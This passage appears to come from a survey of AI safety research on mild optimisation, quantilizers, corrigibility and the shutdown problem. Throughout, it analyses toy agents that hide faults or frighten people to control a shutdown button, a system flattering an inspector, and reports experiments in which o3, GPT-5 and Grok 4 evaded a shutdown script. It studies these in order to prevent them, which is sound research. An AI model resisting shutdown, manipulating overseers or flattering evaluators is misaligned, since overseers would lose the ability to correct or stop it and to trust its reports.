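The last two actions make up the top 10%, so each becomes ten times as likely. The quantilizer nearly always finds an undervalued firm, which is better than most people manage, but it causes a crash one time in a hundred instead of one in a thousand. With q = 1, it would imitate people. As q approaches zero, it becomes a maximiser restricted to actions that people sometimes take.

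### A bound on costs that nobody has named

Taylor proved that a quantilizer's expected cost is at most 1/q times the expected cost of following the base distribution. The proof takes a few lines. Let D(a) be the probability of action a under the base distribution, and Q(a) its probability under the quantilizer. Actions above the cut-off have Q(a) = D(a)/q, an action at the cut-off may have less, and all the others have zero. Therefore Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q for every action. Now let c(a) be any cost that is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all the actions gives:

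Σ Q(a) × c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a) × c(a)

The left side is the quantilizer's expected cost, and the sum on the right is the expected cost of the base distribution. If c is 1 for a disaster and 0 for anything else, expected cost is the probability of disaster. If people cause a disaster one time in a million, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 causes one at most 100 times in a million.

The proof holds whatever c measures, whether that is market crashes or a harm nobody has thought of. The bound applies to every such cost at once, so the designers don't have to choose which variables to protect. None of the impact measures has a guarantee this general.

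The information about what people want is in the base distribution. Human traders seldom crash the market, because they have money in it, fear prison and have learned from other people's mistakes. If the designers built the base distribution from the behaviour of people trying to cause a crash, the theorem would still be true, but the quantilizer would be dangerous. Somebody therefore has to choose whose behaviour the system imitates.

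A base distribution with no such information provides little protection. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) includes quantilizers in its analysis of power-seeking, using a base distribution that makes every option equally likely. Suppose 90 out of 100 options involve seizing resources. An option drawn from the base distribution then has a 90% chance of seizing resources, and the quantilizer's bound on that probability is 0.9/q, which rules out nothing when q is 0.9 or less.

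A uniform distribution can still help if the designers have some other reason to think that bad options are rare. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, consider an agent whose reward signal is wrong in a few states. The agent explores every state, picks one at random from those with high observed reward, and stays there. If 100 states have high observed reward and the signal is corrupt in two of them, the agent ends up in a corrupt state 2% of the time. A maximiser would always choose a corrupt state if that state showed the highest reward. The designers supply the assumption that corrupt states are a small minority.

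### Hidden harms and hidden benefits

Taylor also proved that no other strategy has a better guarantee of this kind. Suppose a strategy makes some action 1,000 times as likely as it is under the base distribution. For all the designers know, that action may account for all the hidden harm, so the expected harm could be 1,000 times what it is under the base distribution. To guarantee a factor of at most 100, a strategy must therefore never make any action more than 100 times as likely. A quantilizer scores highest on the stated goal within that limit because it gives the best actions as much probability as the limit allows.

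Common ways of mixing imitation with optimisation lack this protection. For example, an agent might score each action on its usefulness and its resemblance to human behaviour, then take the action with the highest total. If people take that action one time in a million, the agent has made it a million times more likely.

The theorem assumes that hidden harm is never negative, so it doesn't cover actions with hidden benefits. Suppose half of the actions people take have a hidden harm of 100 and the other half have a hidden benefit of 100. The average hidden harm is zero, and applying the theorem anyway would put the quantilizer's hidden harm at zero too. But if the harmful actions score higher on the stated goal, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 takes only those, and its average hidden harm is 100.

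Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, analyses hidden effects that can be either beneficial or harmful. If only the benefit is limited, quantilizing still gives the best guarantee, with an extra loss that depends on the limit. If only the harm is limited, the best guarantee comes from either plain maximising or plain imitation. If neither is limited, only imitation has any guarantee. This last case may be the realistic one for a system acting freely in the world, since ordinary human actions can have enormous unforeseen consequences, both good and bad.

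Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks in which the stated reward was a poor guide to what the designer wanted:

| Task | Stated reward | What the maximiser did |
|---|---|---|
| Drive a car out of a valley | Distance to the right | Stayed on the right-hand hill without finishing |
| Make a one-legged robot hop | Forward lean | Leaned forward and fell over |
| Play pinball | Score in the game | Trapped the ball so that it bounced for ever |

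The quantilizers learned from records of human play, ranked by the stated reward. They beat the maximisers on all three tasks. With q = 0.01, the quantilizer controlling the hopping robot did much better than a plain imitator, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitators at driving and pinball. Pinball was the only task to which the theorem applied. Carey notes that the quantilizers had only samples from the base distribution and learned to copy the best of them imperfectly, so the bound for an exact quantilizer did not strictly cover them.

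### When one outcome depends on many choices

The factor of 1/q applies to a single choice. If a quantilizer makes n choices that bear on the same outcome, the factor can grow to (1/q)^n. This follows from the inequality that Carey uses, Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q. The probability of a sequence of actions is the product of the probabilities of its steps, so each step can contribute another factor of 1/q. With q = 0.01, a disaster that takes three steps can become 100³, or one million, times more likely. If people cause it one time in a million, the upper bound on the probability that the quantilizer causes it is 1, which rules out nothing.

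If each trade's risk doesn't depend on earlier trades, the expected harms add up and the factor stays at 100. The problem is harm that builds up over several steps. A market crash may need a dozen trades, none of them very unusual, and a system that picks slightly lucky-looking trades all day can end up making all of them. MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

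Designers could have the system choose a plan for the whole year at once, so that the factor of 1/q applies only once. But the system would then be limited to the top 1% of year-long plans that people might follow, which is a much smaller improvement than taking the top 1% of trades every hour.

Even with a single choice, a quantilizer is of little use for tasks at which people almost never succeed. Suppose people asked to cure a disease would find a real cure one time in a billion. With q = 0.01, a quantilizer finds the cure at most one time in ten million. Suppose also that one time in a million people would propose a plan that scores just as well on the stated goal but kills the patients. If the designers lower q until only these two plans remain, the quantilizer chooses the deadly one about 999 times out of 1,000. Lowering q helps only if good actions are reasonably common among those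 that score very highly. This is a serious limitation for tasks like copying a strawberry cell by cell.

No one has a complete list of human actions and their probabilities. A language model trained on human writing is the obvious substitute, but its output may imitate a careless person or a machine pretending to be helpful. In a discussion in the newsletter of the research organisation Forethought, the proposer of a different approach said that how to train a quantilizer is an open problem.

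### Aiming for enough

Quantilizers are a precise version of an older idea, satisficing, which means accepting any action that is good enough. A satisficer told to make 100 paperclips may take any plan that is expected to make at least 100. It could order them from a stationery firm, but it could also build a maximiser, which would certainly make enough. MIRI argues that a quantilizer can avoid this, because handing a decision to a maximiser would be very unusual under a base distribution of human behaviour. A satisficer has no such distribution, and no limit on how much its plan may harm other people.

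A satisficer can also turn into a maximiser if it tries to be as sure as possible of reaching its target. Once it has 100 paperclips, it can still raise the probability of success slightly by counting them again, guarding them or removing anyone who might take them.

Aspiration-based agents are meant to meet a target instead of maximising. The user sets a range for the expected result, such as between 90 and 110 paperclips, and the learning procedure looks for any policy whose expected result falls within it. If the target is a probability of success, the user sets it well below 100%, so the agent gains nothing from endless precautions. The approach's developers argue that nobody can formalise human welfare well enough for a powerful agent to maximise it safely, and conclude that powerful agents should not maximise anything.

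Critics reply that an agent that maximises nothing makes no sense, since a utility function will fit any agent with consistent preferences, just as one fits the machine that prints 7, 2, 9. The developers answer that fitting a utility function to an agent does not make it a maximiser if no search for a maximum produced its behaviour. This seems right, but it doesn't show that the behaviour is safe. An agent could meet the target of 100 by tossing a coin between a plan that makes no paperclips and a ruthless plan that makes 200. Another critic objects that a capable agent with the wrong goals could do terrible damage without maximising anything. The developers agree, and say that avoiding maximising is necessary for safety but not sufficient.

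### An agent with no use for the outside world

Another way to limit optimisation is to limit what an agent could gain by it. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2020) describes BoMAI, a system that shares a sealed room with a human operator. The operator asks for something and gives rewards for the answers. The system tries to maximise its reward for the current episode only, and the episode ends as soon as the operator opens the door. By the time its actions can affect the outside world, the system has received all its reward for that episode, so taking over the world would gain it nothing, even if it knew how.

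A sealed room is not enough for a proof, because the system might misunderstand its situation. It plans using the model of the world it considers most probable. Some models correctly predict every reward so far but also imply that later events outside the room affect the reward. A system that believed one of these models would have a reason to influence those events. Cohen and colleagues make such models improbable by penalising every model for the computer memory it needs. They assume that an accurate model of this dangerous type always needs more memory than a perfectly accurate model of the system's actual situation, because the dangerous model must also represent part of the outside world.

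Given this assumption, they prove that the probability that the system uses only harmless models after some point approaches 1 as the memory penalty gets stronger. They also prove that the system eventually earns at least as much reward as a human mentor who sometimes takes over to show it what to do. As evidence for the assumption, they report that among better-than-average programs on a public leaderboard, those for larger simulated environments used more memory. This is consistent with the assumption but far from enough to establish it.

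The theorem is one of the closest results in this literature to a guarantee that a system won't seek power, and it does not rely on a description of human values. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021) repeats the claim that nobody has shown such a result for any other single algorithm for general intelligence. But the theorem applies only in the limit, after an unspecified amount of time. For the period before that, Cohen and colleagues argue informally that the system would learn early on that opening the door ends its rewards, well before it knew enough to make elaborate plans for the outside world. The algorithm also needs far too much computation for anyone to run.

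The operator defines the task by giving rewards based on human judgement. The system can therefore earn rewards for answers that convince the operator, whether or not they are correct. Cohen and colleagues consider this fairly safe, because operators who discover a faulty answer can try again, better informed. But they can do so only if they survive the consequences of the faulty answer. As in the story about the paperclip program, an answer could do great harm once somebody carried it out.

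### Paying for distance from a base policy

Developers of language models use a method related to quantilizing, though usually for practical reasons. They start with a base model that predicts human text, then train it to earn reward while charging it for moving away from the base model. The usual measure of distance is the KL divergence:

Distance = Σ π(a) × log(π(a) / D(a))

Here π(a) is the probability of action a under the new policy and D(a) its probability under the base. If the training objective is expected reward minus β times this distance, the best policy has a simple form, which *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives in an appendix:

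π(a) is proportional to D(a) × exp(R(a) / β)

R(a) is the reward. With β = 0.5, one extra point of reward makes an action about 7.4 times as likely relative to the others, and ten extra points make it about 485 million times as likely. A quantilizer can raise an action's probability by a factor of at most 1/q.

The difference remains if the designers set a fixed limit on the KL divergence from the base distribution. A quantilizer with q = 0.37 has a divergence of about 1, using natural logarithms, and can make a one-in-a-million disaster at most 2.7 times likelier. Another policy with the same divergence could raise the probability of that disaster to about 9.5% by changing only how likely the disaster is. This is possible because KL divergence limits the average change but not the largest one. However, an action with zero probability under the base distribution keeps zero probability at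 any finite divergence.

How much this matters depends on how large the errors in the reward can be. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that Goodhart's law depends critically on how quickly large gaps between the true goal and the measure become rare. When they become rare slowly, meaning the distribution of gaps has a long tail, optimising the measure can work against the goal. Thomas Kwa and colleagues have studied the same problem for policies with a KL penalty.

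A small calculation shows how a long tail defeats the penalty. Suppose the reward overestimates the true value of each action by some error x. With a light tail, the share of actions with an error above x is e⁻ˣ, and with a heavy tail it is 1/x². The policy behaves exactly like the base 99% of the time and spends the other 1% on the actions with the largest errors:

| Base probability of those actions | Distance | Extra reward, light tail | Extra reward, heavy tail |
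|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 0.08 | 0.14 | 20 |
| One in a trillion | 0.22 | 0.28 | 20,000 |

This extra reward is all error, so nobody is better off. With the light tail, the reward grows only about as fast as the distance, so a moderate penalty keeps the system from going further. With the heavy tail, no fixed penalty is enough. The quantilizer's bound holds with either tail, provided the average error under the base distribution is finite.

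### Imitating a learned predictor

These calculations assume that the base policy is trustworthy. In practice it is a model trained to predict trustworthy people, and Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this makes an enormous difference.

The argument concerns an ideal predictor that uses every hypothesis a computer program can express and gives shorter programs more weight. For any hypothesis about how the people behave, there is a second that makes the same predictions until some unprecedented event, then predicts ruthless pursuit of high reward. No data from before the event can distinguish the two. If the second hypothesis's program is 20 bits longer, its weight stays at about a millionth of the first's. If an agent waits for the event and then behaves as the second hypothesis predicts, the predictor therefore gives that behaviour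 a small but nonzero probability, and the agent's total distance from the predictor is at most about 20 bits, or 14 in natural units.

The theorem's general limit on this distance depends on the length of the programs needed to describe the goal, the event and one further number, and not on how trustworthy the people were. More training data helps only because it makes simple unprecedented events rarer, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens more slowly than any computable function that grows without limit. To exclude near-maximal reward, a designer would need a very tight budget and could hardly ever relax it.

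They also tested for the same effect in a real language model, Mixtral. One copy played a teacher and another a student, and the teacher was rewarded when the student's replies sounded positive. The base policy was Mixtral itself, and the teacher had a total distance budget of 10 or 20 for each conversation. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward, so the teacher learned to say nothing, which led the student to say nothing either. Switching to silence used much of the teacher's budget, but staying silent then used very little. Another language model, judging pairs of transcripts, preferred the untrained teacher to the budget-10 teacher 85% of the time and to the budget-20 teacher 89% of the time.

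A budget of 10 corresponds to behaviour that the base would produce about once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 human teachers would repeatedly meet a student's remarks with silence, so the predictor probably overestimated how likely silence is. They say the experiment supports only parts of the theory, because silence was simple, but not because it earned high reward, and because the theorem concerns an idealised predictor that nobody can build.

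The proposed solution is a more pessimistic predictor. It keeps a set of the most plausible hypotheses about the people and assigns each action the lowest probability that any of them gives. Suppose one hypothesis gives three actions probabilities of 70%, 30% and 0%, and another gives them 60%, 20% and 20%. The pessimistic predictor uses 60%, 20% and 0%. These add up to 80%, and the system asks a person for help the other 20% of the time. If the true hypothesis is in the set, the predictor never rates an action as more likely than it really is, and it gives zero probability to anything the people would never do. Staying close to the predictor is then at least as strict as staying close to the people.

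In theory, this result fixes the weakest point of the approach. It requires that the people reliably avoid something, but not that anyone describe what they avoid. However, the true account has to be among the hypotheses, and the method is impractical to compute. Cohen and colleagues also concede that ruling out inhuman behaviour may rule out much of what a superhuman system could do.

### Whether mild optimisation is better than an impact measure

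As a backup in case a system's goal is wrong, Demski prefers mild optimisation (approaches such as quantilizing) to impact measures. An impact measure still lets a system optimise as hard as it can for a formula that doesn't exactly match what people want. When designers block one bad plan, the system may switch to a similar one that the formula doesn't cover, even if nobody can identify that plan beforehand. He also thinks a slightly wrong impact penalty could make a good goal worse. His preference is partly a matter of taste, since he finds quantilizing theoretically nicer than any impact measure he has seen.

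He concedes that a mild optimiser may negligently cause a catastrophe that a low-impact system would have tried hard to avoid, but he considers negligence the easier problem to deal with. He also doubts that anyone can be confident in either approach yet, because it is hard to be sure that a system will not badly violate human preferences when their nature is so unclear.

Critics of mild optimisation worry more about a system that gets its way through ordinary-looking behaviour than about negligence. A quantilizer avoids bizarre actions, but a system that understood people far better than they understood it might not need any. If it chose every sentence from the top 1% of things a person might say, it could talk its operators into almost anything, and the quantilizer theorem would not prevent this because of the repeated-choice problem. Others think the safety of the base distribution matters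 more than the precise trade-off between safety and usefulness. The quantilizer theorem assumes that the base distribution is safe, and the pessimistic predictor ensures this only if the people being imitated are safe to copy.

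## Requiring deference to people instead of specifying their values

A persuasive enough system could talk its operators out of stopping it, even if it never did anything unusual. Some researchers therefore want a system with no incentive to stay in control. If it accepted correction whatever its goal, people could give it a partly wrong goal, watch what it did, and then change the goal or switch the system off, so they would not have to state their values in advance.

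People's corrections would still give the system some information about what they want, but the hope is that designers can build corrigibility itself without it.

### A core that aliens might share

Yudkowsky has suggested that corrigibility may have a fairly simple central principle that doesn't depend on the details of what humans value. If so, aliens who wanted a corrigible AI would arrive at the same principle, and so would an AI building another AI.

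John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, had mostly ignored corrigibility, partly because he expected a system with the right values to be corrigible anyway, to the extent that people want it to be. Yudkowsky countered that if people value corrigibility, anyone who hopes to give a system human values will have to express corrigibility mathematically, so both approaches require solving the problem.

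Wentworth's sketch starts with an AI that builds another AI. The parent AI would want its child to work with it as if the two were a single optimiser pursuing the parent's objective, and the rules that achieve this probably include some form of corrigibility. A person and a machine could follow the same rules, with the person as the parent. If the principle behind these rules is mathematically simple, it should be easier to find inside a trained system than the whole of human values. Wentworth offered this as a best guess and did not define the principle.

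The principle is hard to formalise. One reader proposed a formula that rewards a system for the mutual information between a person's command and the system's action, plus the mutual information between the action and the change in the world. Wentworth replied that a system could earn this reward without obeying. If someone types 1 to turn a light on, the system might respond by laying a coin heads up. The command has affected the world, but the light is still off. A defender of the method answered that the formula had left out a term for information flowing from the world to the user, which should make the mapping from commands to outcomes more natural. Without some such addition, the formula measures how much the command changed the world, not whether it produced the requested change. Any test that ignores which outcome is which has the same weakness.

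Another reader doubted that corrigibility is much simpler than human values. To carry out an order as intended, a system has to know a lot about how people expect others to carry out orders, including when to stop. A system that knew this could perhaps carry out the order "build a good world" well. But the reader also thought that "whatever these people care about" is far more compact than a list of the things they care about. The rules of deference could therefore be the same for people and aliens, even if the resulting behaviour depended entirely on who was giving the orders.

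### Paying an agent not to mind its button

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, ask for much more than an off-switch. Their corrigible agent tolerates or helps attempts to alter it or turn it off, does not manipulate or deceive its programmers, and tends to repair safety measures that break. It also preserves the programmers' ability to correct it, including in any new agents it builds. They study the problem in miniature, through an agent with a shutdown button, and set five requirements for its utility function:

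- The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
- It has no reason to prevent a press.
- It has no reason to cause one.
- It builds other agents only if they obey shutdown commands too.
- Otherwise it pursues its normal goal.

In their model, the agent acts, the programmers press the button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. An obvious design uses the normal utility function, U_N, if they leave the button alone, and a function that rewards shutting down, U_S, if they press it. Suppose normal work is worth 10, shutting down is worth 4, and the chance of a press is 50%. The agent's expected utility is then 7. Hiding a fault would reduce the value of normal work to 9 but cut the chance of a press to 10%. That would raise the expected utility to 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 4, or 8.5, so the agent hides the fault.

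Raising the reward for shutting down to 20 gives the agent the opposite incentive, to get the button pressed. It expects 15 if it does nothing special, and 18.9 if it gives up 1 to raise the chance of a press to 90%, perhaps by frightening people. Soares and colleagues prove that a low enough reward for shutting down always favours manipulation to prevent a press, and a high enough reward favours manipulation to cause one.

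Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, had imagined a guard with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first hint of betrayal. An AI planning to misbehave would simply have to take control of the explosives, the detonator or the guard as well. He suggested making it indifferent instead. Soares and colleagues adapt his idea by adding a correction, f, to the shutdown function:

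If nobody presses the button: U = U_N

If somebody presses it: U = U_S + f(a)

f(a) = E(U_N | no press, a) − E(U_S | press, a)

Here a is the agent's first action and E is an expected value. The correction adds the utility the agent would have expected from normal work and subtracts the utility it expects from shutting down. Its expected utility is therefore E(U_N | no press, a) whether or not anyone presses the button. With the correction, hiding the fault yields 9 and leaving it visible yields 10, however much hiding it would change the chance of a press. The agent still shuts down after a press, because its second action cannot change the correction.

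Arbital's *Utility indifference* describes this kind of switch between any two utility functions as the most basic form of value learning from observation. When someone presses the switch, the agent learns what people want, even though its designers didn't specify why anyone might press it.

Unfortunately, until the agent sees whether anyone has pressed the button, it behaves as if nobody will. Suppose U_N is 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. An agent that just watches expects 5. But it could build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. With the arm in place, the button stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads, so an agent that behaves as if there will be no press expects 10 and builds the arm. An agent that could not reach its button might commit itself to doing damage after any bad luck, so that people would press the button.

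The agent also has no reason to make its creations obey. Suppose it is writing software for heavy machinery, and software that responds to the button takes a minute longer to write. The agent will leave out that feature to save the minute, even if machinery that nobody can stop is a disaster under U_S, because the correction compensates for the entire loss. Armstrong's own version avoids this problem but makes the agent act on false beliefs and accept bad gambles.

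Soares and colleagues think that the problem with the arm might be fixed by a different way of reasoning about what would happen if the shutdown button were not pressed. They are less hopeful about the machinery, since the refund is what makes the agent indifferent. It is also unclear what they should require, because an agent that put preserving its shutdown behaviour above everything else might use enormous resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down.

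### Why ordinary preferences extend to the button

In 2024 the philosopher Elliott Thornley proved three theorems that suggest it would be difficult to do better with a cleverer utility function. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, lists six conditions that the main theorem assumes. Five are familiar from decision theory. For example, an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C, and its preference between two options does not depend on what else is available. The sixth is that the agent cares only about results, not about whether it has tampered with the shutdown button. An agent that meets all six conditions reliably prevents a press if it prefers what it expects to happen without one, and reliably causes a press if it prefers what it expects to happen after one.

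Only an agent with no preference either way would leave the button alone, and the other theorems suggest that such agents are rare and not very useful. An agent that discriminates finely between outcomes will seldom be exactly indifferent. A patient agent will give up more now to control the button, because it cares more about what happens later. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a paper on the governance of AI agents, emphasises that discrimination and patience also make an agent useful.

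Thorstad accepts the proof but doubts that agents will be indifferent to tampering. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat what it finds than leave it, but drops it when told to. An agent might similarly prefer to keep running and still stop on request. People who urgently ask a machine to stop also probably have a reason, so a machine that cared about the consequences for people would take the request as evidence that continuing could be harmful. If it also cared about respecting their wishes, it would not regard obeying and disobeying as equally good just because they led to the same results.

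This is a good objection to using the theorem as evidence that catastrophe is likely. But it doesn't help anyone who wants to make an agent safe without specifying its values, because Thorstad's agent is safe only if it already cares about human welfare or human wishes. Thornley wanted an agent that would allow shutdown even if training had given it the wrong goal.

Experiments on language models have not settled the dispute. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a list of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would run a shutdown script. Thorstad reports that o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, the most capable of the thirteen, evaded the script in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to comply reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later found that three leading models stopped resisting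 when the instructions explained how to comply. No catastrophe was at stake in the task. The models may also defer because they have learned what people mean, which is different from deferring whatever their goal.

### No preference about when the end comes

In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) looks for a property simple enough to train reliably. He argues that even an aversion to resisting shutdown is complicated, because what counts as resisting depends partly on what people want. For example, a system is resisting if it avoids an early shutdown by manipulating its user, but not if it does so by satisfying them.

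A trajectory is the whole course of an agent's life up to shutdown. Thornley's alternative is for the agent to have preferences between many trajectories of the same length, but none between trajectories of different lengths. He calls this POST, for "preferences only between same-length trajectories". It is defined without reference to people or resistance.

By "preference" he means only a pattern of behaviour. An agent prefers A to B if it always chooses A, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random. Someone might choose at random between mint and pistachio ice cream, and also between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, but always choose mint with chips over plain mint. No single scale of utility fits this pattern, because if mint and pistachio had the same utility, adding chips would make mint better than pistachio. The theorems about the button assume that a small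 improvement always breaks a tie, and POST avoids them by dropping that assumption.

It may seem that such an agent would choose at random between resisting shutdown and allowing it. But Thornley argues that a competent agent in the real world never regards any length of life as impossible, so its actions only change the odds. In his example, an agent that cares about nothing except paperclips knows that people want to switch it off:

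| | Allow shutdown | Resist |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of shutdown after one step | 90% | 10% |
| Paperclips in that case | 1 | 0 |
| Chance of shutdown after two steps | 10% | 90% |
| Paperclips in that case | 3 | 2 |
| Expected paperclips | 1.2 | 1.8 |

An ordinary maximiser resists shutdown. Thornley's agent compares resisting with allowing shutdown separately for each length of time it might run. In either case, resisting leaves it with one fewer paperclip, so it allows shutdown, even though people would reject its goal.

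The proof requires some further assumptions, mainly that an agent will not give anything up to change the odds between results when it has no preference among them. For example, someone who likes every flavour equally would not bribe an ice cream seller to bias the wheel that picks their flavour. Given these assumptions, the agent never resists shutdown if allowing it would be better for the agent at some length and no worse at any other.

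Resisting shutdown nearly always uses up time or energy, but Thornley discusses exceptions. The agent might happen to build its paperclip factory on top of the only button, so he recommends providing several ways to shut it down. It might also take surviving a struggle as evidence of its own power, and so expect 10 paperclips after resisting and surviving, instead of 2. Neither action would then be better at both lengths, and the theorem would not determine which one the agent chooses. Thornley replies that surviving with hardly any effort would be even stronger evidence of power, so the agent would put very little effort into resisting. He also thinks the agent could most easily make helpers by copying itself, and the copies would share its lack of preference.

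To be useful, the agent must be willing to wait for a larger reward. Thornley derives a rule under which the agent adds up its expected utility for each possible length of time before shutdown, ignoring how likely each length is. Suppose it can put $1 in its user's account now or $3 one step later, with a 1% chance of shutdown in between. Taking the dollar now scores 1 if the shutdown happens and 1 if it doesn't, for a total of 2. Waiting scores 0 and 3, for a total of 3, so the agent waits.

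However, ignoring the odds can lose the agent money. If the later payment were $1.50, the agent would take the dollar, although waiting would bring in about $1.49 on average. Designers could train it to give more weight to outcomes in which it runs longer, but it would still give up nothing just to keep running, which might be a problem for a machine that needs maintenance.

Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, tested a way of training this property. Their agents collected coins in grids of up to 5 by 5 squares, where stepping on a button delayed shutdown. An agent played the same grid repeatedly with no memory of earlier rounds, and its reward for a coin depended on how often it had already chosen the same length of life:

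Reward = λ^(n − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

Here c is the coin's value, m is the most the agent could collect in a life of the chosen length, i is the number of the round, k is the number of possible lengths, and n is the number of earlier rounds in which the agent chose this length. Cullen and colleagues set λ to 0.9. With two possible lengths, an agent that chose the longer life in its first two rounds would get 0.9 times the basic reward if it chose the longer life again, and 1.11 times if it switched. The agent cannot remember its earlier choices, so its best policy is to choose a length at random.

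They scored neutrality by how evenly an agent divided its choices between lengths, and usefulness by the share of available coins it collected at the length it chose. With two lengths, both scores have a maximum of 1. On 200 grids not seen in training, an agent trained with PPO scored 0.75 for neutrality and 0.74 for usefulness, and one trained with another standard algorithm did slightly better on both. A language model choosing from written options scored 0.96 and 1.0. The grid agents were also 11% and 18% more useful than agents trained with an ordinary reward, perhaps because choosing at random kept them from overfitting.

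Thorstad objects that this definition of usefulness leaves out a large loss. A neutral agent would press the button only half the time, even if pressing it let the agent collect a thousand times as many coins. Cullen and colleagues accept that the expected number of coins would be closer to the everyday meaning of usefulness, but they avoid that measure because an agent would have to prefer longer lives to do well on it. The experiments show that the training works in small worlds, but the claim that a more capable agent would let people switch it off still depends on Thornley's theory.

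### Ranking obedience above the task

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, leaves the agent with competing goals but ranks them strictly. From highest to lowest priority, the goals are: wait for human approval before acting, keep the off-switch working, tell the truth, keep its impact low (using a version of attainable utility preservation) and do the task. The agent maximises a weighted sum of its scores on the five goals, with weights far enough apart that lower goals can't outweigh higher ones.

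If the task score runs from −1 to 1 and the impact score is either 0 or −1, the weights 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1 satisfy Nayebi's conditions. Waiting scores 1 and acting without approval scores −1, a difference of 14 when multiplied by the weight of 7. The agent could gain at most 13 elsewhere by acting (8 for truthfulness, 3 for impact and 2 for the task), so it always waits.

Nayebi's Theorem 1 covers a single round in which the agent and a person may each see only part of the situation. It proves that the best policy is to wait, leave the switch alone, tell no lies and minimise impact, and then to do the task as well as possible. The proof assumes that the agent maximises perfectly and that the five scores are accurate. The designer builds in much of the result by making waiting the top-ranked goal. The theorem adds that no combination of lower-ranked goals will outweigh it.

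An agent can satisfy all this and still do harm. In one of Nayebi's examples, the proposed action is worth −2, shutting down is worth −1, and a careless overseer approves everything, so the agent obeys and the result is −2. Nayebi proves that the expected result is never negative if the overseer instead refuses whenever the action looks worse than shutting down, and shutting down is not harmful on average. The overseer supplies the judgement about what is good, and Shah's picture of an assistant that asks people what they want relies on people in a similar way.

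Theorem 3 covers many rounds, scores learned with some error, and agents that create other agents with the same five goals. It limits the probability that the agent ever acts without approval, lies or takes an irreversible step. Its main weakness is that the agent must care little enough about later rounds that the penalty for one violation exceeds anything it could gain afterwards. Otherwise, it might break a rule now for larger rewards later.

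According to Nayebi's appendix, raising the weights can achieve this only if each step of delay cuts the value of a reward by more than two thirds. If each step multiplies the value by 0.3, a reward five steps away counts for about 0.2% of its full value. Over ten rounds, the theorem's limit on the probability of a violation is then about 73,000 times the combined learning and planning error, times a further factor that depends on the weights. The errors would have to be tiny for this limit to rule anything out.

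For more patient agents, Nayebi suggests clipping rewards to a narrower range. But clipping the total reward equally in every round would also reduce the penalty for a violation, so this may not help. The theorem gives a guarantee for short-sighted agents, but people would mostly want a deferential agent for long projects.

### Removing the reason to influence someone

Designers can try to remove an unwanted incentive instead of outweighing it. *Agent Incentives: A Causal Perspective* (Everitt et al., 2021) analyses incentives with diagrams in which arrows run from causes to effects. An agent can have a reason to control a variable as a means to its reward only if a path of arrows leads from its decision through that variable to the reward.

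Suppose a system plans bridge repairs, and its score is the quality of the repair plus any change in an inspector's opinion of the system. The diagram has two paths:

plan → quality of repair → score

plan → inspector's opinion → score

The inspector's opinion lies on a path to the score, so the system may have a reason to influence it. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt proposed a remedy in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022). The designers name the variables that the system should not use as a means, which the paper calls "delicate". They then reward only the effects that do not pass through those variables. Here they would calculate the score as if the plan had left the inspector's opinion unchanged:

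| Plan | Quality of repair | Change in opinion | Ordinary score | Path-specific score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound repair | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Poor repair with a flattering report | 4 | 5 | 9 | 4 |
| Sound repair, less time on site, risks explained | 5.5 | 1 | 6.5 | 5.5 |

The system flatters the inspector under the ordinary score, but does the sound repair and says nothing under the path-specific score. It might still influence her by accident, because the method removes only the system's reason to influence her.

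Utility indifference fits into the same framework because it removes the agent's reason to control whether anyone presses the button. But an agent with no reason to interfere with an instruction may also have no reason to maintain the equipment that carries it out, as with the machinery that did not respond to the button.

The calculation doesn't require anyone to decide which opinions the inspector should hold, but someone has to name her opinion as the variable to protect. If her deputy's opinion also affects the score but is missing from the diagram, the system may flatter the deputy instead. As in the tests for goal-directedness, choosing the variables brings in some information about what people want.

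The last row of the table shows that the system also has no incentive to explain the risks to the inspector, even though the inspector would find this useful, because explanation works through the same arrow as flattery. A designer who wanted explanations without flattery would have to divide that arrow into acceptable and unacceptable kinds of influence.

### Whose orders, and what counts as obeying them

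In these formal models, who is in charge is already settled. Soares and colleagues refer to "the programmers" and Nayebi to "the human", but a hospital's system might receive conflicting orders from a doctor, a patient and the hospital's owner. A purely physical rule, such as obeying whoever presses the button, would be value-neutral but would give a thief as much authority as the owner. An agent with utility indifference would not even lock a door to keep the thief out if doing so set back its other goals at all, because it won't sacrifice anything to change the chance that the button is pressed.

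The natural reply is to use a pointer that identifies the people in charge by name, password or legal office. Whoever chooses the pointer then decides whose values count.

The list of requirements also reflects judgements about what is desirable. Soares and colleagues want an agent to have no reason to bring about its own shutdown. Thorstad drops this requirement because he does not assume that encouraging shutdown would be bad when the agent's own actions would lead to catastrophe.

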